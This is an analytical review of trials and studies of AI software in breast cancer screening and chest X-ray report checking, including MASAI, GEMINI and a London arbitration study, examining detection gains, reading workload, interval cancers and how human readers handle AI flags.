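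The test has two weaknesses. The groups only rule out simple decision trees, so a more complex model might find in the same nine facts what the physicians appeared to know. Admission could also make urgent treatment more likely, which would link the decision to the outcome even if the physician had no special insight. Alur and colleagues think this second problem is limited because a different specialist usually decides on treatment and because they also counted patients who returned after being sent home.

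### Selective double reading in Sweden

The MASAI trial tested a simpler rule, under which the women with the highest AI scores got a second reading. In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) analysed 105,915 women in southwest Sweden whom the trial had randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or standard double reading.

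In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The second radiologist could see the first one's assessment, as is normal in the region. In both groups, radiologists could refer a difficult case to a meeting where two of them decided together whether to recall the woman.

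Besides choosing the number of readers, the software showed radiologists the risk score as they read. For scores of 8 to 10, it also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were supposed to display only after reading the images unaided. It also flagged the 1 per cent of examinations with the highest scores, and radiologists were told to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

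The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which took two years of follow-up to measure. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported it in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
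| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings. They made 83 more recalls and found 76 more cancers, so there were only 7 more false alarms. An interim analysis by Lång and colleagues, covering the first 80,000 women, had found a similar pattern, but the increase in cancers was not quite statistically significant. The time saved could be less than 44 per cent if high-scoring examinations take longer to read.

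Differences in radiologists' skill probably don't explain the extra cancers, because the same 16 radiologists covered both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's examinations to read. Fewer second readings can't explain them either. The likelier causes are the marks, the scores and the instruction to recall women in the top 1 per cent, but the trial tested all of these together with selective double reading. A third group, with the same AI support and two readers for every woman, would have shown how many cancers were missed because some women had only one reader.

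### What the interval cancers show

The trial's organisers decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if it led to no more than 20 per cent more interval cancers than double reading. The observed rate was 12 per cent lower. Allowing for chance, the true figure could be from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher, which meets the organisers' standard but does not show that AI reduced interval cancers. Gommers and colleagues also counted fewer invasive interval cancers in the AI group (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but they present these comparisons only as descriptive.

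The rates imply 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared before the next screening. If all the additional cancers had been about to cause symptoms, interval cancers should have fallen by much more. Some of the gap may be chance, and many of the additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. The rise in sensitivity does not show whether the additional cancers were harmless, because finding harmless cancers also raises sensitivity.

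*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, takes the more favourable view that the extra detection suggests a real benefit. The types of cancer found give that view some support. Hernström and colleagues report that 53 of the 76 additional cancers were invasive, and that the AI group had no more of the low-grade in situ cancers least likely to progress. Results from the next round of screening would be stronger evidence, because radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group then if AI mainly found them earlier.

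### The check that low-scoring cases lose

Selective double reading removes the second reader from cases where the software has missed a cancer. If a cancer gets a score of 3, only one radiologist can prevent a false all-clear, and that radiologist has seen the reassuring score.

Many interval cancers, the ones that screening misses, score too low to get a second reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* tested the version of Transpara used in MASAI on past examinations. That version gave the top score to 87.1 per cent of screen-detected cancers but 45.0 per cent of interval cancers, so more than half of the interval cancers would have had a single reader. A newer version gave the top score to more of the screen-detected cancers (93.5 per cent) but not to more of the interval cancers (44.5 per cent).

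A second reader would not have found most of those interval cancers, though, since they had already passed through screening. The women who lose out are those whose cancer scores below 10 and is missed by the first reader, but would have been found by a second. The earlier estimate of 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women implies that second readings would find about 23 cancers in a group the size of MASAI's AI group. If 13 per cent of these scored below 10, as screen-detected cancers did, selective reading would miss 3 of them. Cancers that one reader overlooks are probably harder for the software to detect too. If they scored below 10 as often as interval cancers did, selective reading would miss 13. Both numbers are well below the 76 additional cancers found, although the missed cancers would be in different women.

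This estimate assumes that the single reader is as careful with low-scoring examinations as with any others. That may not be true, because in experiments by Alberdi and colleagues on early mammography software, readers recalled far fewer cancers when the software had marked nothing. The fall in interval cancers in MASAI, from 93 to 82, is somewhat reassuring, but the total can fall even if one group of women is harmed. For example, 13 more interval cancers among low-scoring women and 24 fewer among high-scoring women would give the same totals.

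Most interval cancers are weak evidence of the quality of reading. Lång and colleagues cite research in which only 20 to 30 per cent showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. Among the 93 in the double-reading group, that would be between 19 and 28 women. A more precise test would run the software on the double-reading group's mammograms, which nobody did during the trial, and compare interval cancers among low-scoring women in the two groups. Radiologists could also re-examine those women's earlier mammograms. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021) used such a review in 429 women to separate missed cancers from those with minimal signs or none.

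The results may also depend on the setting. All the reading took place at one Swedish centre, on images from one manufacturer's machines, and only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. A programme that wants to keep every second reading could add the software after both readers have finished, as in the GEMINI study, but this would save no reading time.

### Gatekeeper or second opinion

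In a stricter system, no human would read a case with a low score. Some American clinics already use software this way to check for diabetic retinopathy, and patients with a negative result are not referred to an eye specialist. Dai and Singh (2024), in *Using AI as Gatekeeper or Second Opinion*, call this using AI as a gatekeeper and compare it with a system in which a specialist sees every patient first and then consults the AI. MASAI falls between the two, because a radiologist read every scan and the AI's score determined only whether a second radiologist read it too.

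Their mathematical model assumes that the first diagnosis acts as an anchor. When the second diagnosis differs, the specialist compares how likely each is to be the mistaken one. If the first is more likely to be mistaken, the specialist always adopts the second. Otherwise, the specialist adopts the second with a probability equal to the first's likelihood of being mistaken divided by the second's.

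The same two opinions can lead to different decisions depending on which came first. For example, a patient has a 10 per cent chance of glaucoma, an eye disease that specialists often miss. The specialist has a sensitivity of 60 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent, and the AI has 95 and 90 per cent. The AI diagnoses glaucoma and the specialist does not. The chance that the patient is healthy and the AI wrong is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. The chance that the patient is ill and the specialist wrong is 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.04. If the AI went first, the specialist always overrules it. If the specialist went first, they switch to the AI's diagnosis with probability 0.04 ÷ 0.09, or 44 per cent.

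Applying Dai and Singh's formulas to 1,000 such patients, 100 of whom have glaucoma, gives these results:

| Arrangement | Missed diagnoses | Unnecessary treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist alone | 40 | 45 |
| AI as gatekeeper | 43 | 5 |
| AI as second opinion | 26 | 43 |

The gatekeeper does best when a missed diagnosis is as harmful as an unnecessary treatment, and the second opinion does best when a missed diagnosis is three times as harmful. Dai and Singh find more generally that the gatekeeper tends to suit low-risk patients and the second opinion high-risk ones. Gatekeeping does not always increase missed diagnoses. When the AI is more sensitive than the specialist and the patient's risk is high enough, an initial positive result from the AI can stop the specialist from wrongly dismissing the disease.

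Under the model, using no AI is best for some patients at intermediate risk, such as those with a risk between 31 and 35 per cent in one example. An AI gatekeeper would miss too many cases among them, and an AI second opinion would cause too many unnecessary treatments. Extra information can't hurt a specialist who weighs it correctly, so this result depends on the model's assumption that specialists combine the two opinions badly in a particular way.

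Dai and Singh also applied the model to data on 210 patients, 47 of whom had glaucoma. When they set the cost of a missed diagnosis at three times that of an unnecessary treatment, using AI as a second opinion cut the expected cost by 38 to 68 per cent compared with no AI. These savings come from a simulation with assumed accuracy rates, and no specialist used the AI. The model also treats the specialist's errors and the AI's as independent, which they seldom are. Because it assigns no cost to the specialist's time, it cannot be used to judge when another human opinion improves accuracy enough to justify the staff needed.

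## Sending back cases that experts had passed

A screening programme can also keep both readers and run the software after them, reopening only cases they have cleared. Unlike selective double reading, this adds work, so its value depends on how many cleared cases people must recheck to find one real miss.

### Two readers, then the software

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports the GEMINI study, in which a screening centre in Aberdeen, Scotland, ran such a check from February to October 2023. Two people read each mammogram, and a third made the decision when they disagreed. None of them could see the output of the software, a commercial system from Kheiron Medical Technologies named Mia. Mia advised recalling every woman whose examination scored above its operating point.

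Staff saw the software's advice about a woman only if they had already decided not to recall her. Two or three senior readers then looked at the mammogram again, with up to three suspicious areas outlined in yellow, and made a final decision. If staff had decided to recall a woman whom the software would have cleared, the recall stood.

Because the software's opinion stays hidden until the human decision is final, a low score or an unmarked image cannot reassure the first readers. Missing marks seemed to have that effect in Alberdi and colleagues' experiments. Hiding the opinion also lets researchers trace every extra recall and every extra cancer found to the added step. The first readers may still change their habits once they know that a check follows. De Vries and colleagues suspect that taking part in a study made the first readers perform better than usual, but after a few years these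 readers might come to depend on the check.

Among the 10,889 women in the analysis, routine reading found 106 cancers. The software flagged 1,345 women whom the readers had cleared. Senior readers reviewed these cases and recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. That is about 122 reviews per extra cancer, although with so few cancers the long-run figure could plausibly be from about 70 to 245. This step alone raised the number of recalls by 11.3 per cent. A fifth of the women recalled this way had cancer, close to the 21.9 per cent among the centre's routine recalls.

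### What the reviews took

A member of the team timed the reviews with a stopwatch.

| Length of review | Reviews | Women recalled | Cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 848 | 7 | 3 |
| 30 to 60 seconds | 357 | 19 | 4 |
| 1 to 2 minutes | 114 | 19 | 2 |
| 2 to 5 minutes | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| Not recorded | 10 | 5 | 0 |

Nine in ten reviews took no longer than an ordinary reading, which averages 59 seconds. If each timed review is assumed to have lasted the midpoint of its time range, the total is about 12 hours, or a little over an hour for each extra cancer found. Two or three people took part in each review, so finding each extra cancer took between two and three hours of senior readers' time.

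The check must increase overall reading time, because every review came on top of the routine readings. Because the reviews were short, De Vries and colleagues conclude that it does not. By their count, the check increased the number of human readings by 6 per cent, but they counted each review as the work of one person. Two or three people took part in each review, so the increase was between 12 and 18 per cent.

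The reviewers dismissed 1,290 of the 1,345 flags. In 54 per cent of these, earlier mammograms showed that the area had not noticeably changed. In another 30 per cent the marked area looked benign, and in 7 per cent it was calcium in a blood vessel. Most of the rest were old surgical scars, areas where previous tests had found no cancer, or marks where the reviewers saw nothing. The software did not use earlier mammograms. A version that did might have spared the reviewers several hundred cases, though it could also miss a cancer that grows too slowly to look different.

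### Choosing a stricter operating point

De Vries and colleagues used the same scores to calculate the results at a stricter operating point. The software would have flagged 896 women, and the reviewers would have recalled 45 of them and found 10 cancers. Recalls would have risen by 9.3 per cent, and reviewers would have done about 90 reviews for each extra cancer found. The more sensitive setting used in Aberdeen required 449 more reviews and 10 more recalls than this to find one more cancer.

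An earlier version of the same software had shown a similar pattern in Hungary. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes how a screening provider with four sites introduced the software as an extra check after double reading. Ng worked for Kheiron.

| Phase | Women | Reviews | Women recalled | Extra cancers | Reviews per cancer | At a stricter setting (simulated) |
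|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pilot, one site, 2021 | 3,746 | 396 | 6 | 6 | 66 | 89 reviews, 5 cancers |
| Extended pilot, four sites, 2021 | 9,112 | 1,024 | 22 | 13 | 79 | 274 reviews, 11 cancers |
| Routine use, four sites, 2022–23 | 15,953 | 1,186 | 48 | 11 | 108 | 457 reviews, 10 cancers |

The extended pilot included the first pilot's site and months, so the total is 24 extra cancers, not 30. In the first pilot, one senior radiologist did all the reviews, and every woman they recalled had cancer. In routine use, fewer than a quarter of the women recalled had cancer. By then, the provider had already raised the operating point to reduce the workload.

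An even stricter setting would have cut the reviews in the extended pilot and routine use from 2,210 to 731, and the extra cancers from 24 to 21. The last three cancers therefore took about 490 reviews each, close to the figure for the last one in Aberdeen. A programme deciding how sensitive to make the software needs to know this figure as well as the average number of reviews per cancer, because the last few cancers are the ones that a change in the setting would find or miss.

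During the pilots, the Hungarian sites recalled some women who had already received the all-clear. In routine use, the sites waited for the extra review before giving women their results.

### Live results and simulated savings

The University of Aberdeen's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*, a press release about GEMINI, also reports a potential cut in workload of more than 30 per cent. The extra cancers were found in actual patients, but the workload saving was estimated by simulation. De Vries and colleagues compared 17 ways of using the software and tried only one on patients, in which the software checked cases after two readers.

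To estimate the saving, the researchers used the records of women whose cases two people had read. They calculated what would have happened if the software had replaced the second reader whenever it and the first reader both cleared a woman. They set the software to a more sensitive operating point than in the live check, so that it would clear fewer women. Their main result combined this calculation with the live check.

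| Use of the software | Human readings | Recalls | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check after two readers (live) | +6% | +11.3% | +10.4% |
| In place of the second reader when it and the first both clear a woman (simulated) | −37% | −12.2% | No change |
| Both together (partly simulated) | −31% | −0.8% | +10.4% |

The simulated part accounts for all of the workload saving and also keeps recalls from rising. The saving falls to 25 per cent if two people carry out each extra review, and to 19 per cent if three do. Three other combinations did slightly better on recalls and workload, with savings of 33 to 36 per cent, but found fewer extra cancers.

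Such a simulation assumes that the first reader would have made the same decisions without a colleague reading after them. But a reader who knows that no other person may look at the mammogram could recall more women to be safe, or could read less carefully because they trust the software. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully assess such changes. In MASAI, radiologists actually skipped the second readings, so its 44 per cent reduction includes any effect on how they read.

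According to the same press release, AI could cut the time to notify affected women from 14 days to 3. The live check alone could not have done this, because it added a step before the final decision.

### Would another look have found the cancers anyway?

Gerald Lip, who directs breast screening in the region, says in the release that "without AI, doctors would not have caught these cancers as early". GEMINI cannot fully support this, because no group of cleared women had another human review without the software. The reviewers also had other advantages over the first readers. They were all experienced, worked in twos or threes, and were told to recall women even for subtle changes that might point to cancer. A panel with the same instructions and no software might have found some of the 11.

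Reopening cases at random would not have found many cancers. According to an estimate in the release, routine reading misses about a fifth of cancers, which would mean about 26 missed among the women in GEMINI. A random sample of 1,345 cleared women would include three or four of these, and some would be invisible on the mammogram. The software's choice of cases must therefore have contributed a good deal to the cancers found.

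People can also choose which cases to reopen. Four of the 11 cancers had already gone to arbitration, so in each case one of the first two readers had wanted to recall the woman. A rule that sent every overruled recall to a senior panel would have reopened all four without any software.

In a Dutch study, people did the job that software did in Aberdeen. Duijm, Groenewoud and colleagues (2007), in *Additional double reading of screening mammograms by radiologic technologists*, had two technologists, the staff who take the X-rays, read mammograms in addition to the usual two radiologists. AuntMinnieEurope's *Additional double reading of screening mammograms boosts accuracy* reports that among 61,251 mammograms, the technologists flagged 446 women whom the radiologists had not referred. The radiologists reviewed these cases again, referred 80 of the women and found 22 more cancers, about one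 for every 20 reviews.

The technologists' flags were much more selective than the software's, but they had to make more than 120,000 readings to produce them. The number of reviews per cancer can therefore look excellent when it leaves out the work of choosing the cases. The technologists' flags also led to the detection of only 0.36 extra cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 1.0 in Aberdeen, but the two programmes differ in too many ways for this to show that software is better than technologists at finding missed cancers.

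An ordinary second reader offers another comparison for GEMINI. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a study of 99,013 mammograms, the second reader recalled 612 more women and found 82 more cancers. That is about 1,200 readings and more than seven recalls for each extra cancer. In GEMINI, each extra cancer took between 245 and 370 individual readings, counting each member of the panel, and five recalls. Even without a control group, reviewing the cases the software flags looks like a good use of a senior reader's time.

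A late check may add little if the readers have already seen the opinion behind it. *Additional breast cancer detection at digital screening* examined a Dutch programme in which radiologists read mammograms knowing the technologists' opinions. In later sessions, a senior radiologist and the technologists discussed women whose mammograms the technologists thought suspicious but whom the radiologists had not recalled. AuntMinnie's *Can QA sessions help technologists read mammograms* reports that these sessions found less than 1 per cent more cancers. The radiologists may already have acted on the useful warnings during the first reading. Withholding an opinion therefore makes its contribution easier to see, but does not necessarily increase the total number of cancers found.

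### What follow-up could change

De Vries and colleagues cannot yet say how many of the 1,290 women whom the reviewers cleared had cancer, because they do not have the three years of follow-up needed to count interval cancers. The Dutch technologist study suggests that some may have. Duijm and colleagues calculated that referring every woman the technologists flagged would have raised detection from 5.27 to 5.91 per 1,000, or about 39 more cancers. The radiologists' reviews found only 22 of them. In a British study of past mammograms from 50,000 women, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, human arbitrators likewise overruled the AI on some cancers that were found later.

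Follow-up would also help show how much the 11 extra cancers mattered. Seven were invasive, six of them grade 2 and one grade 3, the most aggressive grade. The other four were preinvasive (DCIS), three of them high-grade. Only the grade 3 cancer was both "invasive and high grade", which is how the University of Aberdeen describes most of the 11.

In a German study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) added Transpara, the software used in MASAI, as a third reader for 15,356 women. Its flags added 861 cases to the meetings where readers settle doubtful cases, which led to 149 more recalls and the detection of 10 more cancers. Nine of the 10 were invasive, and all nine were of a low-risk type that tends to grow slowly. Lehnen and colleagues raise the possibility of overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused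 harm. The software also missed 13 cancers that the human readers found, four of which were triple-negative, an aggressive type. The numbers are small and the pattern may be chance, but it supports keeping both human readers.

### Women the software never checked

The Aberdeen centre screened 17,421 women during the study, but a fault in an old computer system kept the images of 4,992 of them from reaching the software. The fault probably did not bias the results, since the readers' cancer detection and recall rates were almost the same for these women as for the others.

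Another 1,260 examinations reached the software but could not be processed, for example because they did not have exactly one image of each of the four standard views. The check cannot help these women even when the computers work properly. Including them lowers the gain from 1.0 to 0.9 extra cancers detected per 1,000 women, and including the women affected by the fault lowers it to about 0.6.

The number of reviews also depends on how well the software's thresholds suit the local X-ray machines. Kheiron recommended recalibrating the software before the study, but the centre had no time to do it and used thresholds from older images. The software then flagged 14.6 per cent of women for recall, compared with 13.0 per cent in the earlier data. Among 10,889 women, that is about 170 more flagged for recall.

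A much larger British trial, EDITH, will fill some of these gaps. According to its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), EDITH will randomly assign clinic days, covering 660,000 women, to ordinary double reading or one of two uses of AI. Women whose images the software cannot read will still count in the results, and the researchers will follow everyone for interval cancers. But AI will replace the second reader in one group, and its scores will determine the number of readers in the other. Neither group adds an AI check after two people have read the images, so EDITH will not provide the comparison that GEMINI lacked.

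### Checking signed chest X-ray reports

Outside screening, a radiologist usually writes a report of everything notable, so software has to compare the image with text. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues, 2024) tested a commercial system that does this, Oxipit's ChestEye Quality, on past X-rays from two Dutch hospitals. One program searched the image for findings that could matter if missed, such as lung nodules, consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material) and a collapsed lung. Another program extracted the findings from the signed report. The system flagged the X-ray if the first program had found something that the second had not.

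A radiologist employed by Oxipit then reviewed every flagged case and forwarded only those with a missed finding that could change the patient's care. Finally, a radiologist at each hospital confirmed or rejected the remaining cases.

| Step | General hospital | Cancer centre | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays checked | 19,637 | 5,467 | 25,104 |
| Flagged by the software | 3,942 | 1,347 | 5,289 |
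| Kept by Oxipit's radiologist | 28 | 19 | 47 |
| Confirmed by the hospital's radiologist | 21 | 14 | 35 |
| Flags per confirmed finding | 188 | 96 | 151 |

Of the 35 confirmed findings, 25 were nodules, 6 were collapsed lungs and 4 were consolidations. The cancer centre needed half as many reviews per finding, mainly because important misses were more common there. The hospital radiologists rejected 12 of the 47 cases that reached them. The finding was not clearly there in 7 of these, was known and unchanged in 3, and did not matter in 2.

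Vague wording in the reports caused many of the false flags. A radiologist who writes "known extensive disease" has seen the nodules but not listed them, so the software treats each one as missed. Topff and colleagues found such wording in 18 per cent of a sample of the flagged reports. Comparing the report with the software's findings also cannot reveal when a radiologist describes a nodule but wrongly calls it harmless, because the nodule appears in both.

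Oxipit's radiologist reviewed all 5,289 cases in less than five hours, at about three seconds each, without access to earlier X-rays. The hospitals never saw the 99 per cent that the radiologist dismissed, and no one else checked a sample of them, so the true number of missed findings could be higher than 35. Oxipit, which sells the service, also decided which of its own software's alarms its customers would see. A vendor has an interest in finding enough errors to justify the price and in sparing customers false alarms. Nothing suggests that either interest affected the results, but an independent radiologist could have tested this by reviewing a few hundred of the dismissed cases.

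### Reviews per useful finding

| Evaluation | Cases checked | Human reviews | Useful findings | Reviews per finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMINI, Aberdeen | 10,889 | 1,345 | 11 cancers | 122 |
| Hungary, routine use | 15,953 | 1,186 | 11 cancers | 108 |
| Germany, third reader | 15,356 | 861 | 10 cancers | 86 |
| Chest X-rays, two Dutch hospitals | 25,104 | 5,289 | 35 missed findings | 151 |

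By this measure, the chest X-ray system was about a quarter more burdensome than GEMINI, but the first review took less than nine minutes per confirmed finding, compared with two to three hours of senior readers' time per cancer in Aberdeen. The findings are not equivalent, however, because biopsy or surgery confirmed each of the Aberdeen cancers, while the chest findings rest on the judgement of one radiologist at each hospital. Topff and colleagues also had no data on what happened to the patients. Because the X-rays were months or years old, the study could not show whether a warning would have come in time to help, which is especially important for a collapsed lung.

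A check with a narrower purpose can need far fewer reviews. Topff and colleagues describe an American system that looked only for unreported lung nodules larger than 6 millimetres on emergency CT scans. It flagged 50 of 19,246 scans, and radiologists amended 34 of the reports, which is about three reviews for every two amendments. CT also shows nodules much more clearly than a chest X-ray does. Such a narrow check raises few false alarms, but it cannot catch any other kind of missed finding.

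## Letting people settle disagreements between a reader and an AI

When an AI replaces one of two human readers, more cases need arbitration, because a radiologist and an AI disagree more often than two radiologists do. The arbitrators must then weigh a colleague's opinion against a machine's. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, by Lucy Warren and colleagues (2026), tested how arbitrators handle these disagreements, using past mammograms from 50,000 women at two London screening centres.

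Google's tool could not process the mammograms of 4,354 of the women, for example because they had implants, and another 44 women had incomplete records. For the other 45,602, Warren's team compared two ways of screening. The human arm used the two original readers' decisions. The AI arm kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader's with the tool's. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases from the two arms. They first looked at the woman's current and earlier mammograms, then saw the first reader's notes and either the second reader's notes or the boxes the tool had drawn.

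The first centre sent a case to arbitration only when the readers disagreed, so if both wanted to recall a woman, she was recalled without discussion. The second centre sent every case in which either reader wanted a recall.

Replacing the second reader halved the number of human readings, from 91,204 to 45,602, but arbitrations rose by 53 per cent, from 3,449 to 5,283. The rise was 142 per cent at the first centre and 22 per cent at the second, which was already arbitrating every proposed recall. Warren and colleagues assume that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading and report a 40 per cent saving in reading time, but their own counts give about 34 per cent under that assumption. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, calculated a saving of 32 per cent for the same tool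 at five centres, including women whose cases it could not process.

### Why half the cancers count as missed

The main test was for non-inferiority, which means ruling out that a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin was 5 percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity was 49.2 per cent in the AI arm and 48.0 per cent in the human arm, and the true difference plausibly lay between 0.7 points worse with AI and 3.2 points better. Specificity was 96.8 and 96.5 per cent respectively. The AI arm passed on both measures, but the margin for specificity was generous, because a 5-point fall would have meant about 2,200 more false alarms, more than doubling the number. Warren and colleagues accept that a smaller margin would have been possible.

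Sensitivity in the study was near 50 per cent, compared with 80 or 90 per cent in other screening studies, because of how the study counted cancers. Women in Britain are invited for screening every three years, and the study followed them for 39 months, long enough to include the next round. Any woman diagnosed in that time counted as having cancer on the original mammogram. Of the 723 such women, 352 had their cancer found at the original screening, 136 had interval cancers and 235 had cancers found at the next round. A method that exactly repeated the original decisions would therefore have a sensitivity of 352 out of 723, or 49 per cent.

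The long follow-up suggests that an AI could have found some of the other 371 cancers earlier, judging by its results before arbitration.

### What arbitration removed

The table counts a cancer as flagged before arbitration if either of the two readers, human or AI, wanted to recall the woman.

| When the cancer was found | Women | Human arm, before arbitration | Human arm, after | AI arm, before arbitration | AI arm, after |
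|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 352 | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Between screenings | 136 | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| Next screening round | 235 | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| All | 723 | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |

Arbitration reduced the AI arm's sensitivity from 32.4 to 8.8 per cent for interval cancers and from 34.0 to 8.1 per cent for next-round cancers. Before arbitration, the AI arm had detected 70 more cancers than the human arm. Afterwards it had 9 more, a difference that could easily be chance. Warren and colleagues conclude that replacing the second reader did not lead to earlier detection.

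Arbitration also prevented many unnecessary recalls. In the AI arm, at least one reader flagged 118 of every 1,000 women without cancer for recall, and the pairs reduced this to 32. In the human arm, they reduced it from 87 to 35. The pairs overruled the tool on 2,307 (74 per cent) of the 3,124 women without cancer it had flagged.

The published rates imply that the tool flagged about 332 of the cancers found at the original screening, and the pairs overruled it on only 13 of these, or 4 per cent. It also flagged about 105 of the cancers found later, and the pairs overruled it on 80 of those, or 76 per cent, almost the same share as for women without cancer. The pairs were very good at recognising cancers that other readers had already recognised, but among the other women the tool flagged, their decisions barely distinguished those who would develop cancer from those who would not.

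### Were the 93 overruled cancers mistakes?

In total, the pairs overruled the tool on 93 women who had cancer or were later diagnosed with it. For 84 of them, experts who took no part in the arbitration had marked where the cancer was or where it later appeared.

| What the tool had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer, and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer, plus other areas | 20 |
| One of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
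| Only areas without cancer | 36 |

In the last group, the pair correctly rejected a box around harmless tissue, but the woman did have cancer. Recalling her might still have helped, since further imaging can find a cancer elsewhere in the breast, but nobody would have known to look there. A misplaced box may also be informative. The tool scores each box partly on features drawn from all four images together, so a high score may reflect something real outside the box. The pairs could not judge this because the tool did not display its scores.

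Mistakes are more likely among the 48 women in the other groups, but a box can be in the right place even when there was nothing to see. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found no abnormality in 82 of them. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reports a lower proportion, 19 of 46, for mammography that builds a layered image of the breast. A careful reader will usually clear marked tissue that looks normal, and a panel that did not would have to recall many healthy women.

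If the pairs had accepted every flag they overruled, they would have recalled 93 women with cancer and 2,307 without, or about 25 false alarms for each cancer. After arbitration, the AI arm had about 4 false alarms for each cancer. The estimate of 25 assumes that the extra tests would have found all 93 cancers, including the 36 that the tool had not located, and it would be higher if they had missed any.

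The clearest errors are the 13 cancers that the original screening had found, because those were visible enough for somebody to act on. The AI is probably not the main reason for these errors, since the pairs in both arms overturned a similar share of the flagged cancers that the original screening had found (26 of 352 in the human arm and 24 of 349 in the AI arm). People looking at the same doubtful mammogram will sometimes decide differently, whether a person or an AI flagged it.

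### Earlier mammograms and missing reasons

The pairs, unlike the tool, could compare a woman's mammogram with the one from her previous screening. Earlier images were available for 75 per cent of the 93 overruled cases, but for only about half of all arbitrated cases in the AI arm. The pairs said the earlier images had changed their decision in roughly two-thirds of the overruled cases that had them (Warren and colleagues give both 66 and 71 per cent). They said the same for 60 per cent of all AI-arm cases with earlier images, so the images mattered only slightly more when the pairs were wrong.

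Warren and colleagues suggest that some pairs were reassured by seeing no change since the earlier mammogram. Senior readers in the GEMINI study dismissed most of their false flags for the same reason, but this reasoning fails when a cancer grows slowly.

The other possible reason is that the tool gave too little explanation. It drew boxes without scores and didn't indicate whether it had found a mass or calcifications. It also drew more misplaced boxes on the overruled cancers, 1.27 per woman compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer, which may have distracted the pairs from the correct ones. Afterwards, 15 of the 21 readers who answered a survey said they "somewhat trusted" the tool, and 12 thought it flagged too many calcifications as suspicious. The pairs were dissatisfied with its assessment in 87 per cent of the overruled cancers, compared with 48 per cent of all cases in the AI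 arm. But their dissatisfaction is weak evidence that poor explanations caused the dismissals, since people who have just rejected an opinion will naturally report being dissatisfied with it.

Warren and colleagues suggest showing the type of abnormality and a confidence value for each box, and giving readers feedback on which flags turned out to be cancer, but they did not test these ideas. An explanation would have to help readers tell the 93 women from the 2,307, and one that only made the tool more persuasive would increase recalls in both groups. Feedback seems more promising, because readers rarely learn what happened to the women they cleared. Before the study, the 22 readers had seen a ten-minute video and 100 practice cases with the answers, and only one had ever used an AI.

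### When the AI reads first

We can't tell from the London results whether the pairs rejected the tool's flags because they came from a machine. The pairs also dropped most of the later cancers that human readers had flagged (59 per cent in the human arm, compared with 75 per cent in the AI arm). The AI's flags may also have pointed to fainter signs. A fairer comparison would show readers equally accurate first opinions that differ only in their source.

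Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, came closer to this. Four radiologists in France each acted as second reader for 220 women, 85 of whom had breast cancer. For about half the women, chosen at random, the first opinion came from a commercial AI, and for the others it came from one of five radiologists. A separate random choice determined whether the second reader was told the source. All first opinions appeared as identical boxes on the image. The second reader could accept, delete or add boxes and had the final say.

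The second readers were more critical of the AI than of human first readers. When first readings were equally correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had read first, mainly because the second readers removed more of its false alarms. But overall, final decisions were less accurate after an AI reading (80.8 per cent) than after a human one (85.0 per cent).

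Both findings can be true because the AI made many more errors for the second readers to correct. The AI alone judged 74.0 per cent of breasts correctly, compared with 84.5 per cent for the radiologists who read first. Per 1,000 breasts, that is 260 errors from the AI and 155 from the radiologists. The second readers reduced the AI's errors by 68, to 192, and their colleagues' errors by only 5, to 150.

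Sossavi and colleagues separate two effects of putting the AI first. The total effect, which includes the quality of the AI's readings, was harmful. The "controlled direct effect" holds the correctness of the first reading constant, so it describes only how the second reader behaves. A hospital deciding whether to buy the software needs to know the total effect. The direct effect matters to someone who wants to improve the software, because it suggests that a more accurate first reading could do well in the same arrangement.

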